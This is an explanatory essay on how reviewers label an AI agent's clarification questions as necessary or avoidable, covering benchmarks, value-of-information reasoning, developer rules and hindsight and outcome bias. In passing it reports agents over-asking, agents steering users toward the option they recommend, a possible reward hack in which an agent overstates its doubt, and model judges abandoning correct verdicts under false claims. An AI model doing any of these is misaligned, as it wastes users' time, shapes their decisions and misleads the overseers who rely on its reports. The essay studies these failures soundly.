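# Judging after the fact whether an AI agent's question to its user was necessary

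## Agents that ask questions, and those who judge the questions later

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running code, searching files, changing databases and sending messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a large study by Anthropic of how people use its agents, including its coding agent Claude Code, uses a similar definition. People give an agent a task and leave it to work. Partway through, the agent may lack a fact or a decision that its user could supply. The question it can then ask the user is called a clarification request.

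A reviewer may later label an agent's question necessary or avoidable. Developers use these labels to compare and train agents. Labelling is harder than it sounds because the reviewer can already see the answer, which often makes the question look pointless.

### How an agent asks

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and requests a tool call, such as a database query. A surrounding program runs the call and returns the result, which the model reads before requesting the next call. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the loop runs until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. That message often answers the original request, but according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, it may also be a follow-up question. OpenAI calls everything from the user's input to the agent's message a turn.

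An agent can also ask questions in the middle of a turn, through a dedicated tool. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes how the company built one for Claude Code after two other designs failed. The developers first let the model attach a list of questions to its plan, which confused it because the answers might contradict the plan. Next they told it to write its questions in a fixed text format, but it added stray sentences or dropped some of the options. In the version they kept, the model submits its questions through a tool call, the user sees them in a window, and the agent's loop pauses until the user answers. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, each call can hold one to four questions with two to four options each, and the pause can last indefinitely. Permission requests use the same mechanism, but with those the user approves or rejects an action the agent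 has already chosen, whereas the answer to a clarification request helps determine the action.

Other agents limit how long they wait for an answer, or keep working in the meantime. OpenClaw's manual page *Ask user* gives its question tool a default limit of 15 minutes, after which the agent carries on with its best judgment. Under the page's rule, the agent should ask only when it cannot proceed without a decision that belongs to the user, and never for something it could work out from the request, the code or a sensible default. In September 2026 OpenAI released test versions of Codex with a question tool that does not stop the turn. According to the developer blog post *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4* (2026), the agent gets an immediate acknowledgement, continues with work that does not depend on the answer, and receives the reply in a later turn. A question that stalls a job in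 one product may therefore only require the user to glance at a notification in another.

Suppose a user tells an agent to clean up the customer table in a company database. The agent finds duplicate records and asks whether to archive or delete them. The user picks "archive", and the agent does what it would have done anyway. A tool like Anthropic's passes along the text of the question, the options and the user's choice. None of that shows what the agent would have done without a reply, or whether the user minded the interruption.

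### What Anthropic counted in Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study found that, across 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on tasks of minimal complexity. Users also interrupted the agent more on complex work, but the agent's own stops rose faster, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

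The researchers sampled 500,000 completed turns to find out why the agent stopped. The five most common reasons are below, each with a question that can't be answered from the percentage.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | What a judge would still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Would the user have been happy with the agent's own pick? |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Could the agent have run the test itself? |
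| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Did the files or earlier messages already settle it? |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Did the task need that access? |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Had the user already agreed, and could the user undo the action? |

The archive question would fit at least three of these rows because it offers a choice, clears up a vague instruction, and gives the user a say before the agent removes anything.

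The reasons came from Claude itself, which read each pause with the surrounding session and grouped similar cases. The researchers then merged and renamed some of the groups by hand. Privacy constraints kept them from reading the underlying sessions, but they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. The list is also incomplete, as its shares add up to 92%.

Anthropic took the rise in questions on harder tasks as a sign that Claude has some calibration, meaning that it tends to doubt itself when it has reason to. The company cautioned that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent explores the code and asks questions before proposing a plan, may affect how often it asks. This caveat is important because the counts don't record whether each question was necessary, so the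 totals would be the same if half the questions had been useless. Complex tasks also offer more occasions for questions, good or bad, which alone could produce some of the increase.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines who makes the decisions in agentic coding sessions. A model read the transcripts of about 400,000 sessions, listed the meaningful decisions in each and attributed every one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do), and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Whether to archive or delete customer records looks more like a planning decision, so the agent in the story asked the party who usually makes such decisions. That is a small point in favour of the question, but it doesn't show that this particular user cared about the choice.

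Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, had a far smaller sample but did judge the agents' questions. They measured how much an answer improves the result when it arrives early or late in a task, and found, for instance, that information about the goal had lost nearly all its value once the agent was a tenth of the way through. In 300 unscripted sessions, no frontier model asked within the best window, and the models' habits ranged from over-asking, in 52% of sessions, to never asking. Identifying over-asking requires a measure of what an answer is worth, which a count of stops does not provide.

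### Was the archive question avoidable?

On one view, the question was plainly unnecessary, because the user said "archive", the agent was already going to archive, and the database ended up as it would have without the interruption. On another view, it was a good question, because the agent did not know what the user wanted and a wrong guess might have permanently destroyed records. The first view depends on whether the answer changed the result, and the second on what the agent knew, or could easily have found out, when it asked.

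The story leaves out facts that might matter. The company may keep a written policy on duplicates in a folder the agent never opened. Or perhaps the agent could have archived the records without asking and mentioned it in its closing message, so that the user could object.

The user's answer may also be weaker evidence than it seems. OpenClaw's guidance tells the model to put its preferred option first and mark it as recommended. If the agent in the story did this, the user may have clicked "archive" because the agent suggested it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) provides some evidence for such an effect. In its randomized trial, 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the researchers had randomly assigned to favour one option or another. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time. That figure may not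 carry over to a two-button prompt about duplicates, which is a different kind of choice. Still, when a user's answer matches the agent's plan, the match does not prove that the agent had read the user's wishes correctly, because the agent may have shaped those wishes.

Someone or something has to settle on a label all the same. There are five candidates:

- The test author, who takes a fact out of a task on purpose and so knows beforehand which question the task calls for.
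- A comparison of runs, one with the user's answer and one without, to see whether the result differs.
- The user, who had to stop and reply.
- An outside annotator, who reads the session afterwards and had no part in it.
- A model judge, which is a language model that reads the record and assigns the label.

These judges may disagree about the customer table. Under a comparison of runs, the question would count as avoidable because both runs end with the duplicates archived. A test author who had hidden the company's preference would call it necessary. The user might give either answer, depending on whether the question came on a quiet afternoon or during a meeting.

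### From labels to scores and training

In tests, researchers use the labels to calculate two scores. Question precision is the share of the agent's questions that were necessary. Question recall is the share of the gaps needing a question that the agent asked about. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured both on 300 programming and database tasks. Annotators had planted three to five gaps in each task by removing information, making it vague or adding a contradiction, and a question counted as relevant if it addressed a gap on their list.

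Suppose a task has five gaps and the agent asks 50 questions, and four of them each address a different gap. Recall is four out of five, or 80%, and precision is four out of 50, or 8%. Trinh and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it comes to 14.5%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so an agent cannot earn a good score by asking about everything.

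Precision alone can hide how often an agent fails to ask. On the database tasks, two models from early 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had almost the same precision (55.3% and 54.3%) but very different recall (14.0% and 61.2%). A judge who looked only at the questions the agents asked would have rated the two about equal, although GPT-5.3-Codex did not ask about most of the gaps.

Tests on this scale rarely have a person available to answer, so the replies usually come from a user simulator, a language model that plays the user and normally has access to what the user actually wants. Simulators are more forthcoming than people. Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, collected 79 sessions in which 19 participants answered an agent's questions about planning tasks. After the agent had produced an incorrect plan, 43% of human replies left out the fact that would have corrected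 it, compared with 7% of replies from an uncalibrated simulator. A question can therefore look more productive in a test than it would be with a real user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and found that the simulators also gave more information at the outset. This could have the opposite effect, making a question look unnecessary in a test when a real user's terse request would have called for it.

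The labels have greater consequences when they are used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a numerical reward, and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, applied this to a fairly small model that answered questions about financial tables. The model made five attempts at each problem, with up to three clarification requests per attempt and GPT-4o as the simulated user, and training favoured the attempts that did better than the rest of their group. Part of the reward depended on whether the dataset labelled the original question as ambiguous.

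Before reinforcement learning, the model never asked for clarification. Afterwards, it asked on 87% of the ambiguous questions and on 26% of those labelled clear in the dataset. Anthropic states that it also trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other companies to do the same.

Since training can change an agent's behavior this much, a mistaken label can also affect what an agent learns, not just the statistics. In their own training experiment, Trinh and colleagues gave a model a reward of +0.3 for a question that hit a listed gap and −0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated a gap already resolved. Under that scheme, the model gains 0.3 for the archive question if the test author listed "archive or delete" as a gap, but loses 0.1 for the same question in the same situation if the author thought the choice too obvious to list. An agent that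 is penalized this way often enough may learn to make such choices without asking, and it may choose "delete" for another company's customer table.

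## Defining a necessary question before labelling starts

If nobody has defined "necessary", two careful test authors could disagree about whether to list "archive or delete" as a gap without either making a mistake. Whoever commissions the labels needs a written definition that first settles whether the judge looks at the situation when the agent asked or at the result after the user answered.

Under the hindsight standard, which is based on the result, the archive question was avoidable. Under the foresight standard, which is based on what the agent knew or could easily have found out, the judge can't decide yet, because the label depends on how likely the agent was to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would have done.

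### The value of an answer

Decision theorists worked out in the 1960s how to weigh those two things against the burden of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the method to AI agents and credit it to Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* and Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. The value of information is the expected gain from acting with an answer rather than without it.

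Suppose the agent would archive the duplicates if nobody replied. Let p be the probability that this default is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the burden of asking. Going ahead without asking loses pL on average, while asking imposes c every time but avoids that loss. Asking is worthwhile when pL is greater than c.

If p is 0.2, L is 60 minutes of rework and c is 3 minutes of the user's time (measuring c is a problem for later), asking saves 12 minutes on average and takes 3. At a p of 0.05, the expected saving would equal the 3 minutes spent, so asking is worthwhile at any higher p, even when the agent is 94% sure of the answer.

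Yet at p = 0.2, the user confirms the default four times out of five. Over 100 such tasks, the questions take 300 minutes and prevent 20 mistakes that would have wasted 1,200 minutes. A hindsight judge would still label 80 of the 100 questions avoidable, and a developer who relied on those labels would conclude that the agent asks far too many questions.

The two standards can also disagree in the other direction. If p is only 0.02, asking saves 1.2 minutes on average, which is less time than it takes. But in two cases out of 100 the answer changes the result, and the hindsight judge calls the question necessary even though the agent had little reason to ask it.

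| Chance that the default is wrong | What the answer does | Cases in 100 | Foresight label | Hindsight label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Confirms the default | 80 | Necessary | Avoidable |
| 20% | Changes the result | 20 | Necessary | Necessary |
| 2% | Confirms the default | 98 | Avoidable | Avoidable |
| 2% | Changes the result | 2 | Avoidable | Necessary |

Dong and colleagues use a more general version that covers any number of options. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and works out the expected result of its best action now. For each possible answer to a question, it then works out the expected result of the best action it could take after hearing that answer, and averages these results by how likely each answer is. The value of the question is this average minus the expected result of acting now. With one default and one kind of mistake, the value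 is pL.

The short formula assumes that the agent can only ask or risk the loss, but often it has a safe alternative. *The Value of Information in War* gives the example of someone facing a 10% chance of heavy rain that would ruin a $500 suit, an expected loss of $50. If an umbrella costs $20, they shouldn't pay $50 for a perfect forecast, because the umbrella would keep them dry whatever the weather. A safe alternative limits how much an answer is worth, so a judge who overlooks it will call too many questions necessary.

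### How people decide whether to ask

People seem to take that ceiling into account. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues ran two experiments on when people ask for clarification (*Act or Clarify?*, 2026). In the first, 125 people chose replies in short scenes. In one scene, a customer in a bar asks what drinks there are. The bartender can list everything, name only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer wants. The researchers varied the length of the menu (four drinks or eight) and whether the bartender had a good idea of the customer's taste.

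With the long menu, people asked more often when they didn't know the customer's taste than when they did. With the short menu, not knowing made no clear difference, and they tended to list every drink instead of asking. Listing all four drinks takes little effort and, like carrying an umbrella whatever the forecast, works without knowing the answer.

In the second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they would be to take various actions after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" The kitchen had one, two or three closed cabinets. In the scenes with higher stakes, a mistake might mean breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Going from one option to two raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but adding a third did not raise it further. Higher stakes had a much smaller effect of about 4.5 points (95% credible interval 0.4 to 8.5).

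The lack of any further rise is compatible with the formula. With two identical cabinets the chance of error is already one half, so if asking is worthwhile at all, it probably is in both cases. The small effect of the stakes is harder to reconcile with the formula, which gives p and L equal weight. Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't vary the burden of asking, and their scenes don't include the cases that matter most for labelling, where the agent is fairly sure but could be wrong.

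They also modelled the bar scenes using expected regret, which is how far the best available action is expected to fall short of what full information would allow. This equals the value of a perfect answer. If a perfect reply is worth 1, the expected regret in these scenes is the smaller of the chance that the customer wants the other kind of drink and the effort of listing everything. The model's probability of asking rises smoothly with expected regret.

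The researchers estimated these quantities from the participants' choices. The chance of a wrong guess was 0.49 when the bartender had no idea of the customer's taste and 0.17 otherwise. The effort of a full list was 0.32 for the long menu and 0.11 for the short one. With the long menu, expected regret is therefore 0.32 for an unknown taste and 0.17 for a known one. With the short menu it is 0.11 in both cases, because the effort of a full list is lower than either chance of a wrong guess. With these averages, the model gives a probability of asking of about 62% when expected regret is 0.32, 49% when it is 0.17 and 44% when it is 0.11.

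The model predicted the participants' choices better than versions that ignored either the uncertainty or the effort, but it missed some habits, such as a preference for whichever kind of drink the scene had mentioned last. Tsvilodub and colleagues left the second experiment for future work because they saw no obvious common scale for comparing a long-winded answer with a broken door. Measuring L in minutes raises the same difficulty.

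### Agents that work out the value of a question

To let an agent apply the rule, Dong's team had language models estimate how likely each user intention was and how the user would answer a given question. The tasks included guessing an animal, which earned 1 point if correct, and diagnosing one of 15 medical conditions, which earned 10. With the same penalty per question, the agent kept asking questions in the medical task for several rounds after a rival method, which stopped at a fixed level of confidence, had settled on an answer.

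The agent, which calculates the value of its questions, matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 settings, but it did less well when the penalty for asking was high. On the guessing and diagnosis tasks, at the highest penalty tested, it scored −0.96 while an agent that never asked scored 0, so some of its questions evidently didn't help enough to offset the penalty.

Estimating p may be part of the problem. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for the animals but less so for the diagnoses, where a right answer was worth ten times as much. The two models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. If a judge uses the agent's own estimate of p, any error in that estimate carries over into the judgment.

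Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty Guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, get their probabilities from the tools instead. A tool call has slots to fill, such as the person to phone and the number to use, and the tool's specification lists what each slot accepts. Their system, SAGE-Agent, works as follows:

1. A language model drafts several possible tool calls and marks the slots that the request leaves open.
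2. The agent scores its certainty about each draft. A filled slot counts as 1, an open slot with n possible values as 1/n, and a slot that could hold almost anything as 0.0001. The agent multiplies these together.
3. If the best draft is certain enough, the agent runs it. Otherwise the model writes some candidate questions.
4. Each question earns a score for how much its answer should raise the certainty of the best draft, minus 0.5 for every earlier question about the same slot.
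5. The agent asks the question with the highest score, unless that score is less than a tenth of the best draft's certainty. It uses the answer to rule out values, then starts again.

If "archive or delete" is the only open slot and the two drafts are equally likely, each has a certainty of 0.5. A clear answer would raise one of them to 1, so the question scores 0.5. This is above the cut-off of 0.05, so the agent asks. If the user's reply settles nothing, asking again scores zero because the penalty cancels the gain, and the agent acts on its best guess.

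This score applies the foresight standard, since it depends only on what the agent can see before the answer comes. But it simplifies the formula considerably. It gives two options even odds by default, although an agent might have good reason to think that four users in five would archive. It also has no term for the loss, so a choice between two fonts would score the same as one between archiving and deleting customer records.

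The researchers tested SAGE-Agent on 716 tasks involving documents, vehicle controls, share trading, travel and file systems, with a language model playing the user. On the ambiguous requests, with GPT-4o as the underlying model, it got 59.7% of the tool calls right and asked 1.39 questions per task. The best competing agent got 55.7% right with 2.56 questions, and a basic agent with a question tool got 42.9% right with 2.68. At least in this test, most of the extra questions did not improve accuracy.

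SAGE-Agent also asked 1.08 questions per task when the user's request contained everything it needed. Most tasks include follow-up requests, so it asked less than one question per request. Suri and colleagues note that the ideal would be zero, though the strongest rival asked 2.10 per task. They also used the certainty score as a training reward, giving a question more credit the less certain the agent was. With this reward, a small model's accuracy on a test of when to ask and when to act rose from 36.5% to 65.2%.

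### What else the definition has to settle

**Could the agent have found the answer itself?** Suri and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to call "Alex from work". The contact list has two people called Alex, but only one has a work number. An agent that considers only the wording will ask which Alex the user means. A foresight judge should label that question avoidable, because the agent could have found the answer in the contact list.

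The definition needs to specify how far the agent has to look before asking. It seems fair to expect the agent to open the company's policy folder before asking about duplicates, but not to read ten years of email. A list of places to look would help the judge: the request, the earlier messages, the files the task involves and any written policy the agent can open. Looking can also mislead the agent. For instance, an outdated policy may make it more confident without making a mistake less likely.

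A question was necessary if the decision belonged to the user and the user had not already made or delegated it. Suppose the user is an account manager, and a contract allows only the account manager to approve changes to a client's records. The agent is 99% sure the manager would agree to archiving. If a wrong guess would lose an hour, asking saves 0.6 minutes on average and takes 3, so the question is unnecessary by the formula. But the manager has a right to decide, however predictable the decision is. The harm of bypassing the manager could be added to L, but it is hard to convert into minutes, so a separate clause for the user's decisions is easier to apply.

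An hour of rework is a sensible figure for L, the loss from a wrong default, only if the work can be redone. If the agent would have deleted records that had no backup, the loss might be the records themselves. If they are worth 100 hours of work, a three-minute question is justified whenever p, the probability that the default is wrong, is above one in 2,000. The judge therefore has to know what the agent would have done without a reply. The same question, with the same answer, can be avoidable if the agent was about to archive the records and necessary if it was about to delete them.

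**Would a stated assumption have been enough?** The agent could have archived the duplicates and said so in its closing message. A judge who accepts this alternative is relying on users to read the message. If a user who reads it can reverse the choice in 10 minutes, a wrong default takes 10 minutes to fix instead of 60, or 2 minutes on average at p = 0.2. That is less than the time lost by asking, so the question was avoidable. But if one user in five misses the message and finds the problem only when it takes an hour to fix, the average rises to 4 minutes and the question is again worth asking.

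These conditions can conflict, so the definition should also set the order in which to apply them. The user's right to decide must come before the estimate of p because it is meant to override that estimate. The search for an existing answer also comes early, since a written policy may show that the user has already decided. The judge then compares the burden of asking with that of the least burdensome safe alternative, such as a reversible step or a stated assumption.

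### The developers' own rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes guidance on when to ask questions. If a user's intent is unclear, the model should give an answer that works for several interpretations, or make a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. An agent acting in the world should be more careful and keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low. It should also avoid trivial questions by assuming that users want what an average, reasonable person would want.

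Those instructions match the formula fairly closely. The average person supplies a default and a rough idea of p, and the concern with irreversible consequences raises L. But OpenAI gave no figures, so two judges could apply the same text and disagree about the customer table.

The 2025 text also covers decisions that belong to the user. The agent and user should share an understanding of the task's limits, including how much money the agent may spend and when it must stop for approval. Beyond those limits the agent has to ask, even when going ahead looks like the better choice for the user. But OpenAI warned against limits so narrow that the agent needs approval for trivial steps, because users may get into the habit of confirming everything, and the agent would then learn little from their approval.

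One of OpenAI's examples resembles the customer table. A user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In OpenAI's approved response, the assistant offers to show a list before unsubscribing and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, then asks whether that sounds good. If the user said yes, a hindsight judge would label the question avoidable. By OpenAI's standard, the assistant was right to ask, partly because the user hadn't requested archiving.

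Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the instruction to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions "when appropriate" among OpenAI's guidelines. OpenAI has changed the status of its rules over time, and in the 2025 text a guideline is the weakest kind of rule, which context or a user's history can override without an explicit instruction. The judge may therefore need to know whether the user had shown that they dislike being interrupted.

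OpenAI replaced the 2025 text of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organized around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in practice. The model should still ask for clarification when needed or offer a safer alternative, and should check when a user might regret a request on reflection.

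Users can now explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects, which they couldn't do before. Suppose a user tells the agent to delete duplicates without asking first. Under the new text, a judge has to consider whether that instruction relaxed the usual caution about deletion. The change may matter little, since users could already authorize such actions, but a judge should at least apply the version in force when the agent asked its question.

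Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution for Claude as concerned with character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's document sets out principles and rules of action. He thinks the October update widened the contrast. Rules of action are easier to turn into a labelling guide, because guidance about character leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it. That freedom may suit an agent facing an unfamiliar case better than it suits two annotators who are supposed to reach the same label.

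### Why hindsight still has a place

The foresight standard is hard to apply consistently because annotators can't observe p and have to estimate it. One annotator might put the chance that archiving was wrong at 20% and another at 2%. Both estimates are plausible given the story, but they fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold and produce opposite labels. The hindsight standard needs no estimate. A judge who knows what the agent would have done without a reply and what it did after the reply can determine the label, and a second judge can check it.

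Hindsight labels are also harder for an agent to influence, because they depend on whether the user's answer changed the result rather than on the agent's account of its doubts. If developers instead reward questions asked when the agent says it is unsure, the agent can get more reward by reporting more doubt. Counting the open slots in a tool call, as SAGE-Agent does, partly avoids this problem.

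Hindsight labels are more useful in bulk, because they can be used to estimate p. If answers to 100 similar questions changed the result 20 times, then p for that kind of question is probably somewhere between 12% and 28%. Even the low end is well above 5%, so the agent was right to ask all 100, including the 80 that a hindsight judge would call avoidable when looking at each one separately. Small samples are much weaker evidence. Even when p = 0.2, ten answers in a row will leave the result unchanged about 11% of the time.

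The questions in such a group have to be alike, because averaging questions about fonts with questions about deletions would give a figure that fits neither. The answers also have to reflect what users want. If people click "archive" only because the agent recommended it, the share of changed results will underestimate p. If both conditions hold, a developer can compare the share with c divided by L, which is 5% for the customer table.

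## Deciding what the judge may know: hindsight and outcome bias

A judge applying the foresight standard has to estimate p, the chance that the agent's default was wrong, as things stood when the agent asked. But in most session logs, the user's answer is on the next line. Psychologists have studied how knowing the answer affects such estimates since the 1970s, and they have found two errors, either of which can change a label.

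### The original experiments

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and four possible endings. One group did not learn how the war ended. Fischhoff told each of the other four groups that a different ending was true, and everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account. Students who had heard no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57%. Students also rated the other endings as more likely when told they had happened, whether or not they were true. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, they still rated it as too likely.

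This error is called hindsight bias. Once people know a fact, they overestimate how predictable it was. In the customer-table story, a judge who reads that the user chose "archive" will tend to think any sensible agent would have expected that, and set p too low. If the user had chosen "delete", the same judge might think archiving was obviously a risky guess, and set p too high. In both cases the label moves towards the one the hindsight standard would give, although the judge believes they are applying the foresight standard.

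Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked undergraduates to rate other people's decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Some students read that the operation succeeded and others that the man died. The students rated the physician's thinking higher when the patient lived, even though they had all the information the physician had. Those who were asked whether outcomes should count said they should not.

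Outcome bias is rating a decision by how it turned out. Hindsight bias alone can't explain the result, because the 8% risk was stated in both versions. A judge could likewise estimate p correctly and still rate a question lower because nothing went wrong. This is especially unfair for clarification requests, since things may have gone well because the agent asked.

### Doctors judging doctors

Medical researchers have run several experiments of this kind, because hospitals review decisions after they know what happened to the patient. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners to score trainees' decisions in six written cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in the final sentence, which gave a good or a bad outcome.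 In one case, a trainee gave antibiotics to a breathless patient for suspected pneumonia, without considering or testing for a blood clot in the lung.

The same decisions scored an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patients recovered and 5.25 when they came to harm. The usual pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the average score was a pass or a fail depending on the patients' outcomes.

In every case the resident's mistake was a failure to seek information. An agent that deletes duplicate records without asking makes the same kind of mistake, so this experiment is unusually relevant to agents. If nobody misses the records, a judge may excuse the mistake. Outcome bias therefore makes lucky guesses look acceptable, as well as making good questions look pointless.

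Almost all of the supervisors' comments (97%) were about the reasoning process rather than the outcome, but they averaged 2.35 criticisms per case after a bad outcome and 1.80 after a good one. So a judge's written reasons can discuss only the agent's conduct and still be influenced by the outcome. When the supervisors scored the cases again after writing their comments, the gap between scores for good and bad outcomes was the same.

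In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) added a group that did not learn the outcome. They gave 191 physicians four cases, with care ranging from excellent to poor, and asked whether the care was adequate and how likely a bad outcome had been.

| Case (quality of care) | Rated adequate: bad outcome / none given / good outcome | Estimated risk: bad outcome / none given / good outcome |
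|---|---|---|
| Headache (excellent) | No clear difference | 8.0% / 6.6% / 7.4% |
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% / 84% / 88% | 32.4% / 14.9% / 20.0% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% / 31% / 43% | 43.5% / 32.1% / 31.5% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% / 8% / 24% | 62.2% / 49.2% / 38.2% |

The ratings of adequacy measure outcome bias, and the risk estimates measure hindsight bias. In the abdominal case, physicians who knew of a bad outcome put the risk at 32.4%, more than twice the estimate of those who were given no outcome. A shift of that size in p changes the label whenever the burden of asking, c, divided by the loss from a wrong default, L, falls between the two estimates. For example, a three-minute question that guards against 15 minutes of rework has a threshold of 20%, which lies between them.

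The distortion also varied from case to case. In the abdominal case it came mostly from the bad outcome, while in the chest pain case a good outcome made poor care look better. The outcome hardly affected judgments of the headache case, where the care was excellent. A developer therefore can't correct for the biases by adding a fixed amount to every estimate, and the biases are likely to be strongest in doubtful cases.

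### How easy the answer was to find

Applying the foresight standard also means judging whether the agent could have found the answer itself with little effort, and hindsight can distort that judgment too. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) tested how well ten language models diagnosed patients. In one condition, a model had to decide what evidence to seek without knowing what it would show. In another, it saw the complete case except for the diagnosis, and afterwards worked out which evidence would have led to that diagnosis. At one depth of evidence, the models diagnosed correctly 33.1% of the time when they had to seek evidence and 73.5% of the time when they could see the whole case.

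Suppose the company does have a policy on duplicates, in a file called "misc_notes_3", and the user mentions it when answering the agent. A judge who has read that reply knows which file matters and may decide that the agent should have opened it. But the agent saw only a folder listing 200 file names. To judge fairly, the judge needs the same list and no hint about which file to open.

### Are model judges biased in the same way?

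Early tests suggested that language models are prone to hindsight bias. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) gave 20 models pairs of management problems that differed in one detail meant to trigger a bias. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no effect. Hindsight bias averaged 0.33 and ranged from 0.12 to 0.53 across the models, while random answers scored 0.01. But the models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now well out of date.

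*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) instead found the opposite of hindsight bias in newer models. The models estimated the probability of an outcome in 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In separate sessions, they did this either without knowing what had happened or after being told that this outcome had occurred and that they should set that knowledge aside. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two effort settings) gave slightly lower estimates when they knew the outcome. The average drop was probably at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model and setting.

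One possible explanation is that the models overcorrected. When Jhang left out the instruction to set the outcome aside, estimates were 3.9 points higher for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 points higher for Gemini at the higher setting. The situations also came from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training. Still, the result is fairly encouraging for using a model to estimate p. It is less informative about outcome bias, because the models were predicting events, not rating decisions.

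An experiment in *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) comes closer to outcome bias by studying agents that learn from their own past. Nakayashiki created 256 recurring tasks, each with two tools whose success rates were on record. In a scripted run, an agent chose the more reliable tool, but the tool failed by chance. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, and a new session of the same model was given the lesson and the full record and chose a tool for the next run.

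Across 11 models, the new session picked the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time when it had the lesson, compared with 0.4% when it had an irrelevant note instead. With the lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max picked the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Most of the effect came from tasks whose record did not state that failures were independent. In those tasks, a recent failure might reasonably suggest that the tool was broken. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect.

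An agent that writes lessons like these is in effect judging its own questions. After the user confirms "archive", it might note that it doesn't need to ask about duplicates. Nakayashiki did not test questions to users, but the risk seems greatest for the models most affected by chance failures.

Other people's opinions in the log can also mislead model judges. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. To some prompts they added a note that the text was a revision and had received an earlier score, which they had drawn at random from below the acceptance threshold of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note. The largest drop was 0.71 points, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

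The same team tested GPT-4.1 on messages that people had labelled for compliance with a company's rules. The earlier classifier had got 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when the prompt left out the earlier label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. A developer who asks a model to review old necessary/avoidable labels should expect many of the mistakes to remain if the prompt includes those labels.

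A judge that can check the facts with tools can still be swayed by a false claim. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. They added a sentence in which a domain expert claimed to have reviewed the agent's work and reached a verdict, always the opposite of the judge's own. When the judge had originally been right, the false claim overturned up to 40% of its verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

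In one example, the agent had moved a database to a new system. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived but failed the agent because the expert had said the work was incomplete. In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude models likewise investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the claim. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

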